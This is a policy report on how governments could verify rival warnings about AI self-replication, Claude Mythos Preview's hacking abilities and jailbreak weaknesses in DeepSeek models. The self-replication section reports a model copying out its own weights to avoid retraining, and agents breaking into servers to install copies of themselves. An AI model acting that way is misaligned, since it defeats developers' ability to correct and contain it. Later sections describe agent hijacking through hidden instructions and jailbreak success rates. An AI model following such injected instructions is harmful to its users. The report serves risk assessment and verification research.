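An outbreak on the scale of a major computer worm would be very hard to miss, so it almost certainly hasn't happened. A few copies on rented servers could go unnoticed. Bollinger and colleagues rated the chance of detecting replication from public data as low, and as high only for someone with a regulator's access to company records.

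### What the tests have found

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills that self-replication requires. They cover obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. They were good at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running.

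The institute thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tests were simplified and a real system would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If a system had a 60 per cent chance of getting through each of four stages, it would get through all four only 13 per cent of the time.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already reported in December 2024 that a model from Meta had made working copies of itself in 50 per cent of trials, and one from Alibaba in 90 per cent. They concluded that AI had crossed a red line. In a later experiment, a smaller Alibaba model succeeded 70 per cent of the time. But Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that this smaller model had direct access to the machine it was copying itself to, so it didn't have to break in. An ordinary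 script can copy files and start a program, so the Fudan results are better evidence of skill in system administration than of an ability to spread.

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade added the break-in. They told an agent to get into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, did so in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse. Closed models can't reach their own weights, so the researchers had them install an Alibaba model instead. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, got into the server in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, produced one in 29 of 36. In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human involvement after the first instruction.

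The servers were easy targets. Each had a deliberate weakness and no further defences, and the researchers told the agent which one to attack. Air and colleagues think finding powerful, poorly protected machines on the open internet would probably be the hardest part, and they did not test that step.

When copies of a larger Alibaba model tried to make further copies, they succeeded in 9 per cent of runs at the second step and 6 per cent at the third. Even these low rates could sustain an outbreak, because a copy that fails can try again. At 6 per cent, a copy succeeds about once in 17 attempts, so the population grows if copies survive long enough to make more than 17 each. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. The success rate against properly defended machines would be much lower than 6 per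 cent. Without a good published estimate of that rate, the experiments can't show whether a real outbreak would grow or die out.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested how a worm built around an open-weight model would spread through a whole network. The model was small enough to run on a single chip. They released the worm 15 times, for a week each time, in an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. On average it spread to about 20 machines, or 62 per cent of the network. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. Users can stop an ordinary worm by fixing the particular flaws it relies on, but this one devised a new attack for each machine.

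Most of this work assumed that a replicating model needs at least one powerful chip. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, argue that small models may be only months from spreading across household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), they found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and stronger models could already complete the whole replication process in simplified tests with some security steps removed. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will reach that level around the end of 2026.

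Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, expect copies of such a system to take days to double in number. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) reported that they based this rough estimate on one type of device and one earlier network of hijacked machines, Kimwolf, which infected more than two million devices at its peak.

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described the abilities needed for loss of control as rudimentary and confined to laboratories. They are still confined to laboratories, but the results of May and June show that the ability to replicate is now more than rudimentary.

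There is much less evidence about whether these systems can resist removal. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding. There is also little sign that models would start replicating without being told to, and the AI Security Institute had seen no model attempt it. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt, Denison and others in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, but only after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. For now, an outbreak seems more likely to start with a person releasing such a system on purpose than with a model escaping on its own initiative.

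### WannaCry as a precedent

The WannaCry worm began spreading on the morning of 12 May 2017. It locked the files on every computer it infected and demanded a ransom. Analysts in several countries had samples the same day, because anyone with an infected computer had one. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that his sample tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered it, which turned out to work as an off switch, and the spread slowed sharply about seven hours after it began. By then the worm had shut down computers in about a third of England's hospital trusts. According to the University of Toronto's CleverHans Lab, it disrupted critical infrastructure in 150 countries.

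Governments therefore learned of WannaCry without being warned, much as Sweden learned of Chernobyl, and could confirm it without trusting anyone. They could also see how bad it was and test the off switch by running a sample on an isolated computer. Infections continued despite the switch, and in August 2018 a variant stopped production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

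Finding the culprit took much longer. On 15 May a Google researcher pointed out that an early version of WannaCry shared code with the tools of a hacking group linked to North Korea. The same day, Vladimir Putin blamed American intelligence. His claim had some basis, since the worm spread using a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and failed to keep secret. A British minister said in October that his government was fairly sure North Korea was responsible. The US government formally accused North Korea on 19 December, seven months after the outbreak, and North Korea denied it. American prosecutors did not publish their detailed evidence until September 2018.

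Outsiders could confirm within a day that the event had occurred and could judge its severity within a few days. But they waited seven months for an official answer about its origin and sixteen months for evidence they could examine.

### What another state could check

A self-replicating AI system would probably be harder to notice than WannaCry, which displayed a ransom note on the computers it infected. Air and colleagues list some signs of replication, including large file transfers and heavy use of chips, but these are also routine at any company that works with AI. Bollinger and colleagues' most promising method is to watch for traffic to the few cloud companies that run leading models. This would catch an agent that depends on one of those companies, but not an agent that runs its own model on infected machines.

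A warning could therefore be very useful before the outbreak is large. If the sender names an infected data centre or a range of network addresses, the recipient's engineers can check whether a copy is there. The recipient can then verify the outbreak well before it could have detected it unaided. But the sender may not be able to supply a list of tell-tale files that works everywhere, because Air and colleagues' agents set up each copy a little differently, whereas copies of WannaCry were nearly identical.

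The recipient can judge severity better than it could after a theft of weights, because a complete copy on its territory includes the weights. Its own experts can run the model in isolation to test its abilities, though they might still underestimate it. Earlier evaluations had dismissed small models as too weak to spread, and Guan and colleagues got a different result largely by giving the model better supporting software. Tests that find nothing alarming are therefore only weak evidence that the sender exaggerated.

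If the model is open-weight, the recipient can test its ability to replicate before any emergency. Palisade has published its test environment and the records of its runs, so a Chinese or Russian laboratory can repeat the experiment now. The recipient would then already know that such replication is possible when a later warning arrived.

When a closed model escapes, it creates a conflict that WannaCry did not. Every country the system reaches gets a copy of a model the developer meant to keep secret. The sender of the warning will ask recipients to delete what they find, but some will want to keep a copy. A recipient may also suspect that the sender is calling the model dangerous mainly to get its property back.

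Investigators can use a model's weights to identify who trained it, but not who released it. Palisade's agents copied Chinese models, but the researchers running the agents had no connection to the companies that trained those models. If a system built on one of Alibaba's models spread through American networks, Washington could identify the model within hours and would still have no reason to blame Alibaba or Beijing. Even a closed model could have been stolen and released by someone other than its developer.

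An infected machine might hold some evidence of the AI system's purpose. In Palisade's trial across several countries, each copy passed the original instruction to the next. Investigators who found such an instruction would know more about the system's purpose than Australia knew about the purpose of OpenAI's agent, which could be learned only from OpenAI's records. But an attacker could plant a false instruction.

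A sender that says it can still control the system can demonstrate this if the developer built in a way to stop it, as Guan and colleagues did with theirs. The recipient chooses an infected machine, and the developer stops the copy on it. This would be much better than a promise, but it would show control only over copies that have not changed. Zhou and Freeman stress that without such a mechanism, there is no central switch. The recipient can still count infections in its own networks and see whether the number is falling, but it has to take the sender's word for the number in the sender's networks.

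### How far the hazard is shared

A self-replicating system can spread across borders, and the WannaCry worm hit rivals of the United States at least as hard as its allies. The security company Kaspersky recorded most of its early detections in Russia, and in China the worm disrupted universities and petrol stations. North Korea has very few computers on the internet, so it had little to lose. A state that releases such a system may therefore share much less of the hazard than its victims.

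A state that releases a self-replicating system may also misjudge its own exposure. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a worm aimed at Ukraine. It did more than $10 billion of damage worldwide, according to Guan and colleagues, and some of its victims were Russian companies. So an infection in the country sending the warning does not prove that the country is innocent.

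The type of machine the system needs also affects who is in danger. A model that can run only on data-centre chips mainly threatens the United States and China, which have most of those chips, so their interests would be unusually close. A model that runs on cheap television boxes would spread more widely, and a rich country might suffer more from attacks launched from devices abroad than from infections at home. The danger to each country also depends on its defences. China sends its international internet traffic through a small number of state-controlled gateways, which might let it slow an outbreak that the United States could not.

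Even a well-defended state has a reason to care about infections elsewhere, because surviving copies can spread back to it. Two countries that clean up their networks in different months may reinfect each other, but both may succeed if they do it in the same week. They are like the villagers in Dean's example, who hunt only if everybody joins in. Statements that can't be verified can be useful here, because a government that says "we start on Thursday" has little reason to lie if its own cleanup will fail unless the other side starts then too.

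The sender and the recipient of a warning may still disagree about how drastic the response should be. A state whose own laboratory lost control would probably prefer a quiet technical operation, while its rival might want to disconnect whole networks or demand inspections. Because the sender would then have a reason to understate the danger, the rival would learn more from a warning that called the incident "severe" than from one that called it "mild".

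### The first hours

At first, perhaps not even the developer will know that the system is loose, and nobody else may know. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports METR's judgement that agents of February and March 2026 could not have hidden a large unauthorised deployment from a company that was actively investigating. That is reassuring only if somebody is investigating, and OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the Medicare intrusion. The agents of late 2026 are also more capable than those METR assessed.

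The recipient of a warning at this stage can verify almost nothing, because no copy has reached its networks and the sender's logs could be forged. But if the warning is true and nobody acts, evidence will appear within days. A sender that invents an outbreak therefore risks some damage to its reputation, unlike one that makes a claim nobody can ever check. However, a successful response keeps that evidence from appearing. If the recipient blocks the route the sender named and no copy arrives, it can't tell whether it prevented an outbreak or fell for a false alarm.

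The recipient doesn't need to be sure the warning is true to take an inexpensive precaution. If catching the system early would save a hundred times what it costs to search the recipient's data centres, the search is worthwhile as long as the warning has more than a 1 per cent chance of being true. Repairing a flaw that the sender has identified is useful even if the warning is false. Disconnecting a power grid is disruptive and has no benefit in itself, so the recipient should want to find a copy of the system first. A sender with little evidence would do better to ask for a search or a repair.

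The sender may prefer to say nothing, since nobody abroad need ever know if its engineers remove every copy by the evening. If being caught in a cover-up would harm it four times as much as owning up, it should stay silent only if it believes its chance of quiet success is above 75 per cent. Engineers in the middle of an emergency may well wrongly believe that their chance is that high. Because a growing outbreak eventually becomes detectable, the sender has a stronger reason to speak than OpenAI had in August, when silence looked safe indefinitely.

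Delay would also do more damage with a self-replicating system. OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion for at least 29 days before it told Australia, and the intrusion did not grow in that time. A system that doubled every three days (a figure chosen to fit Zhou and Freeman's "days") would grow about 800-fold in 29 days if it didn't run out of machines to infect.

### What governments plan to do

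RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of how governments should respond. It defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with results that could be catastrophic. Somani and colleagues found no agreement on which abilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and there were no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment might fail if a system had gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed.

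Their recommendations include a shared definition with criteria for detection, tracking of computing resources, mandatory reporting, whistleblower protection and closer international coordination. Tracking computing resources would help most in verifying a foreign warning, because a government that already knows who runs large numbers of AI chips on its territory can have them searched in a day. Tracking would do little against a system running on television boxes.

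Developers now give self-replication less weight in their own rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic removed it from the list of abilities that trigger stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. A company may still test for self-replication, but it is less likely to have a fixed point at which it must tell anyone.

China has more of the general rules and procedures for handling an AI emergency. Its emergency response law sets out four phases: preparing for an emergency, watching for one, dealing with it and rebuilding afterwards. In September 2025 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The committee's broader safety framework, updated the same month, made preventing loss of control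 a principle of governance.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, think current Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They propose that the authorities and computing providers work together to watch for signs of rogue replication, and that providers cut off the hardware if they find it. They took both ideas partly from the RAND study, a sign that experts in the two countries could agree on what to look for. Outsiders know less about what Chinese developers have found in their own models. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication without publishing the results, and Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published any risk evaluations.

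A warning from a rival would test whether these plans make clear which office takes the call, and whether that office can have data centres searched the same day. Australia needed five days to confirm a precise and accurate email from a friendly company, long enough for a system that doubled every three days to roughly triple.

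## A dangerous capability found in a closed model: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far better than earlier models at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. It also said it would not put the model on general sale. The warning was about attacks that had not yet happened, so foreign engineers had no logs to search. The claim was about what a model on Anthropic's computers could do, and Anthropic decided who could try it.

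### The announcement and the restricted release

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out the company's technical case the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. In one experiment, they asked models to write exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model overnight for a way to take over a system remotely, and had a complete exploit by morning.

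Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this. Carlini and colleagues thought the skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which would mean that other developers' models would acquire it too. Anthropic therefore gave the model to about a dozen organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before other models could do the same. It hoped this would help give defenders a "durable advantage". By late May the programme had about 50 partners, and they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

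### Flaws that anyone can examine

The flaws that software makers had already repaired were the easiest evidence to check. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. An engineer in Beijing can install an unpatched version, send it the malformed traffic and watch it crash without any help from Anthropic.

Anyone with the skill to run that test can confirm that a repaired flaw was real, but not that the model found it. A patient human expert might have found it, and a Chinese official has only the company's word that the model worked without help and that the successful run cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues also had few repaired flaws to show, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws they had found were still unpatched and describing them would have helped attackers.

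Many more flaws are now public. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and knew that 629 of the flaws had been patched. It would be hard to attribute so many to a hidden team of experts. But the total covers several Claude models, so it is better evidence that AI can find flaws in large numbers than that Mythos Preview was a large advance over earlier models.

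### Sealed evidence

Anthropic published cryptographic commitments for some of the flaws it could not describe. These use a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work out the file from the string or find a second file that gives the same one. In April, Carlini and colleagues published 15 such strings, each made from a report of a flaw or from a working exploit. They promised to release each document within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw. Anyone can then hash the document and compare the result with the string from April.

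If the two match, Anthropic had the document in April and has not altered it since, so it can't have taken the flaw from somebody who found it in June. Before the release, the string shows only that Anthropic had a file, and Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that the files "could be empty". In April, then, the commitments could reassure a security researcher who was willing to wait, but they gave a Chinese official almost nothing to act on. They did create a risk for Anthropic, because a company that had committed to 15 empty files would be caught within months, and in that respect they work more like a costly signal than like proof.

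Anthropic has since extended the method to a public ledger, which held 7,349 strings in November. An entry shows only the string and a date until Anthropic has notified the maintainer, and it names the software only when the disclosure period ends. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a string first appeared, so a sceptic should rely on their own saved copy of the ledger instead.

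A rival could also ask to open some entries early. By this report's own calculation, if the rival picks 30 entries at random and all are genuine, it can be 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of the ledger is genuine. That would be strong evidence, and it would come in time to be useful. But it would also give the rival up to 30 unrepaired flaws it could use to break into computers around the world.

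### What outside testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

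AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. An ally of the United States would probably accept these results. A Chinese official would have reason to doubt them, because British and American intelligence agencies work closely together, but a report written to frighten Beijing would probably have left out these limits.

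In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure skill at writing exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model at the time, was about three months ahead. Early comparisons had made the two models look equal, partly because some testers had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

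Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have been searching harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a code library that other AI tools had already searched. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in this work were raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered.

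Anyone, including a Chinese analyst, can repeat Epoch AI's arithmetic. But this does not repeat the tests that produced the scores, and some of those scores came from the companies that make the models.

### The charge of marketing

Tom's Hardware called the announcement a sales pitch and objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on 198 manual reviews. Outside experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of those reviews. Anthropic sends the worst-looking flaws for review first, so the 198 were not a random sample.

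Later reviews partly support the critics, because they suggest that the early announcement overstated how serious the flaws were, although the great majority were real. By late May, reviewers had examined 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real, but only 62.4 per cent as high or critical. By November they had examined 6,376 findings of all kinds and confirmed 94.2 per cent. Anthropic engaged the reviewing firms, so a determined sceptic would question the figures.

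flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* went further and called the security story "ALL marketing". Its main complaint was that the Firefox experiment had not used Firefox, only its JavaScript engine without the browser's other protections, and that an older model had found the flaws. Carlini and colleagues had disclosed both facts. The objection is fair against anyone who concludes that the model could break into a normal copy of Firefox. It is weak against the comparison between models, because both worked on the same simplified target. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, later fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

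Other critics disliked having to take so much on trust. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes an expert who did not doubt some of the results but complained that outsiders "can’t evaluate it" and could not tell how much people had helped the model. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin responded to a charge that he had been too alarmist, and said he was "50/50" on whether the model's abilities had been overstated.

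The company had a reason to exaggerate, since it planned to charge the programme's members for the model once their free use ran out. But the evidence on exploits is good enough that marketing alone can't explain it.

### How China reacted

In September 2025, Anthropic had barred majority Chinese-owned firms, including their overseas branches, from using its services, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported. Chinese commentators nevertheless mostly believed the April announcement. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions, found "slightly-grudging esteem" and little open doubt about the model's abilities.

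They argued more about Anthropic's motives. An article for Chinese start-up founders imagined the company choosing whom to protect by how much they paid and how well their values matched its own, and remarked that "collecting protection money makes money too". China-based analysts at IDC, a consulting firm, pointed out that Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies run much of the same software as American ones. They worried that Chinese security firms would have to find and repair the flaws unaided while Glasswing's members got early information. This is somewhat overstated, because patches for open-source software are free to everyone, but the members do get a head start.

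A representative of a Chinese think tank also pressed Anthropic's staff to let China use Mythos during a closed meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, but the staff refused. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*, which summarises a New York Times report, adds that the exchange alarmed the White House and that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

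By August, senior officials shared the concern. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, retelling a Bloomberg report, described officials who saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and resented that China could not have it even for ordinary use. According to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, they also worried about other advanced American models.

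By then, an official in Beijing could establish that the patched flaws were real, that China used the affected software, and that software makers were issuing patches at a record rate. The official could not establish whether the model had found the flaws without much human help or how far ahead it was, both of which bear on severity. Nor could the official establish who else was using the model or whether American agencies had kept a list of flaws for themselves, which bear on containment.

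China could act without settling these questions. Carlini and colleagues advised everyone to install patches faster and to search their own code with whatever models they could get, which is sensible even if Mythos Preview was only slightly better than its predecessors. This may be why so few Chinese experts disputed the claim.

### When proof hands over the danger

The Singapore request shows the main difficulty in proving a capability to a rival. The best way to check what a model can do is to use it. China might have wanted access to test the claim, to repair Chinese software or to attack someone else's, and it would have made the same request in each case. Anthropic could not have given China access for testing without also making the repairs and attacks possible.

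Weaker forms of proof give away less. Showing a rival one unpatched flaw lets it exploit only that flaw, and only until users repair it. Even a patched flaw carries some risk, because Mythos Preview could turn the public notice of a repair into a working exploit without human help. Attackers with a similar model can do the same and use the exploit against anyone who has not installed the patch.

A challenge, which is this report's own suggestion, might work better. The recipient builds a small network, hides a secret phrase in it and sends a copy to the developer. The model breaks in, and the developer sends back the phrase. AISI's exercises work similarly. The recipient learns that somebody got in, but not how. If the network contains only software built for the test, the recipient also learns of no flaws in anyone's real systems. A team of human experts could also break in, so the recipient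 should send a hundred networks at once and set a short deadline. It would still not learn how the model performs against real, well-defended targets.

Biology is harder, because publishing the proof can spread the danger permanently. In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Their work was a warning that the natural virus might be only a few mutations away from causing a pandemic. The details that would let other scientists confirm the warning were also instructions for making the virus. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave those details out, then changed its mind after the teams revised their papers. Both were published in 2012.

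Anthropic could promise to publish its sealed documents after 135 days because most software makers would have had time to repair the flaws by then. Nobody can protect the human population against a new virus in 135 days, so instructions for making one would have to stay sealed. If a developer found that its model could guide an amateur through making such a virus, the model's answers would be the most convincing evidence, but also what the developer would most need to hide. The developer could publish the results of a trial, such as how many amateurs completed each step with and without the model's help, but a rival would have to trust the people who ran it.

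A challenge could help here too. The recipient's scientists could write questions they can already answer and check the model's answers. This would test the model's knowledge of biology without teaching the scientists any new biology. The method can't test for knowledge the scientists lack, which is where the danger might be greatest.

### A shared hazard and a head start

A model that can break into Linux threatens every country that runs Linux, so the hazard is shared. But until others catch up, the state with access to the model can repair its own systems first and look for ways into its rival's. In the earlier formula for bias, this head start lowers the weight on the shared hazard and raises the gain from a reaction unrelated to that hazard. Both return to their previous values as rivals catch up.

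It is also unclear whether the bias exaggerates or understates the danger. A company that sells protection wants more alarm than the facts justify, and so does a government that wants to deter its rival. A government that plans to use the flaws wants its rival to relax. A Chinese official who hears an American claim about Mythos may be dealing with any of them.

This uncertainty about the direction of the sender's bias can make its words more useful. In the cheap-talk model, a bias of 0.25 in a known direction leaves the recipient with no information. If the recipient instead thinks the sender equally likely to exaggerate or minimise by that amount, "mild" and "severe" both carry information, by this report's calculation. An exaggerator says "severe" for anything above 0.25, and a minimiser only for something above 0.75. The recipient therefore estimates the severity at 0.69 after hearing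 "severe" and 0.31 after hearing "mild", and its average squared error falls by about 40 per cent. Both words are informative because both kinds of sender describe the most extreme cases correctly.

The April announcement can be read as a warning, a boast or a threat. A network manager who reads "Our model can break into every major operating system" would see a reason to install patches, a customer would see a good product, and a rival's general would see a new American weapon. The text alone does not settle which reading is right, and the sender's later actions are better evidence.

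Anthropic's conduct partly fits all three readings, as a warning, a boast and a threat. Reporting a flaw to a maintainer makes it useless as a weapon once users install the repair. If Anthropic were stockpiling flaws, it would not willingly give up 5,087 of them, and many of those repairs protect China too. Giving them up supports the warning reading, but it isn't evidence about flaws that an American agency may have found and kept. The price list fits the boast, and the refusal in Singapore fits the threat, even though the ban on Chinese firms was older than the model.

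In June the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models for several weeks, which cost the company sales. Washington would have had little reason to do this if it thought the danger was invented, so Beijing could take it as a sign that the claim was sincere. But governments also restrict weapons exports, and a Chinese official who already suspected that Mythos was a weapon would have seen the cutoff as confirmation.

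### Whether later models settled the matter

Other developers soon reported similar abilities. A Chinese security firm said its AI system found flaws on a scale approaching Mythos Preview's, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing, had reached its "Critical" level. A model at this level can, without human help, either write working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 59 per cent success rate for the model on a benchmark of complete attacks, compared with the 29 per cent Epoch AI lists for Mythos Preview.

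These results make it very hard to argue that the April claims were mostly invented. But they came too late to be useful as verification, because a recipient that waited for them would have lost at least four months it could have spent repairing its systems.

Real attacks have been a less useful guide to how dangerous Mythos Preview is. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported no rise in attacks to match the rise in patches. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a "marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, largely with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Neither the quiet summer nor the busier autumn therefore showed whether Mythos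 Preview was dangerous.

### A government makes the claim

On 1 December AISI published a stronger result than its April one, this time about another company's models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute built in consultation with the NCSC. It had much better security than The Last Ones, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. Specialists had reviewed the design for weaknesses, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

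GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time, which suggests the newer models did not succeed merely because the network was easy. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The NCSC responded the same day with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

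AISI has no model to sell, so it can't be accused of marketing one. It wants British organisations to improve their defences, which gives it a mild reason to sound alarming, and it depends on developers for access. A Chinese official would have more reason to distrust it because Britain is allied with Washington. But Britain is exposed to a powerful model that a foreign company controls, which puts it closer to China's position than to America's. In the formula, Britain gives the shared hazard a high weight and has little to gain from Chinese alarm, so its word should count for more than OpenAI's or the White House's.

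China can't easily repeat the test. Its engineers could build their own hardened network, but the public version of Astra has its safeguards on and would probably do worse. They could instead send AISI a network they had designed for the challenge described above, and AISI would return whatever the model managed to take from it. The engineers would find out whether the model could break into their network, but they would also show AISI how they build their defences.

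## A danger in a model anyone can download: US tests of Chinese models

Anyone can try an open-weight model, unlike Claude Mythos Preview, where Anthropic decided who had access. If one state says an open-weight model is dangerous, a rival can download the same weights and repeat the test. It can confirm it has the same file by comparing hashes, the short strings Anthropic used to seal its documents.

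The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published several tests of Chinese open-weight models. CAISI writes mainly for American companies and officials, but its reports describe dangers in Chinese products, so Chinese engineers can treat them as warnings.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

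In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The ratio alone does not show how often the DeepSeek agents were hijacked, which would be 12 per cent of the time if the rate for the American agents was 1 per cent, and 60 per cent if it was 5.

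CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's training to refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

A Chinese laboratory could check CAISI's 94 per cent figure without its exact questions. If the laboratory wrote 50 harmful requests of its own and the model answered 47, the laboratory could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate for such requests was between about 84 and 98 per cent. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had already found much the same thing in January 2025, when they put 50 harmful prompts from a public collection to the original R1 and it blocked none of them. Two weeks before CAISI's report, DeepSeek's own researchers acknowledged in *Nature* that jailbreaks could make R1 produce dangerous content.

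The 8 per cent is harder to check. Anyone can download gpt-oss, but GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models, and Anthropic bans Chinese-owned firms from using Opus 4. However, a Chinese official deciding whether DeepSeek's model is dangerous needs only the figure for that model. The comparison matters more to a customer choosing between suppliers.

### The evaluations of 2026

CAISI's next major report covered DeepSeek V4 Pro and measured only ability and cost. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models that were about two months old, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private programming test, V4 scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

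DeepSeek may have prepared its model for well-known tests, or PortBench may be unusually hard on Chinese models. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench to find out. But on a public set of hacking exercises, CAISI estimated V4's score at 32 per cent, against 71 for GPT-5.5. That makes the first explanation more likely. Keeping a test private stops developers from training on the answers, but it also stops a rival from repeating the test.

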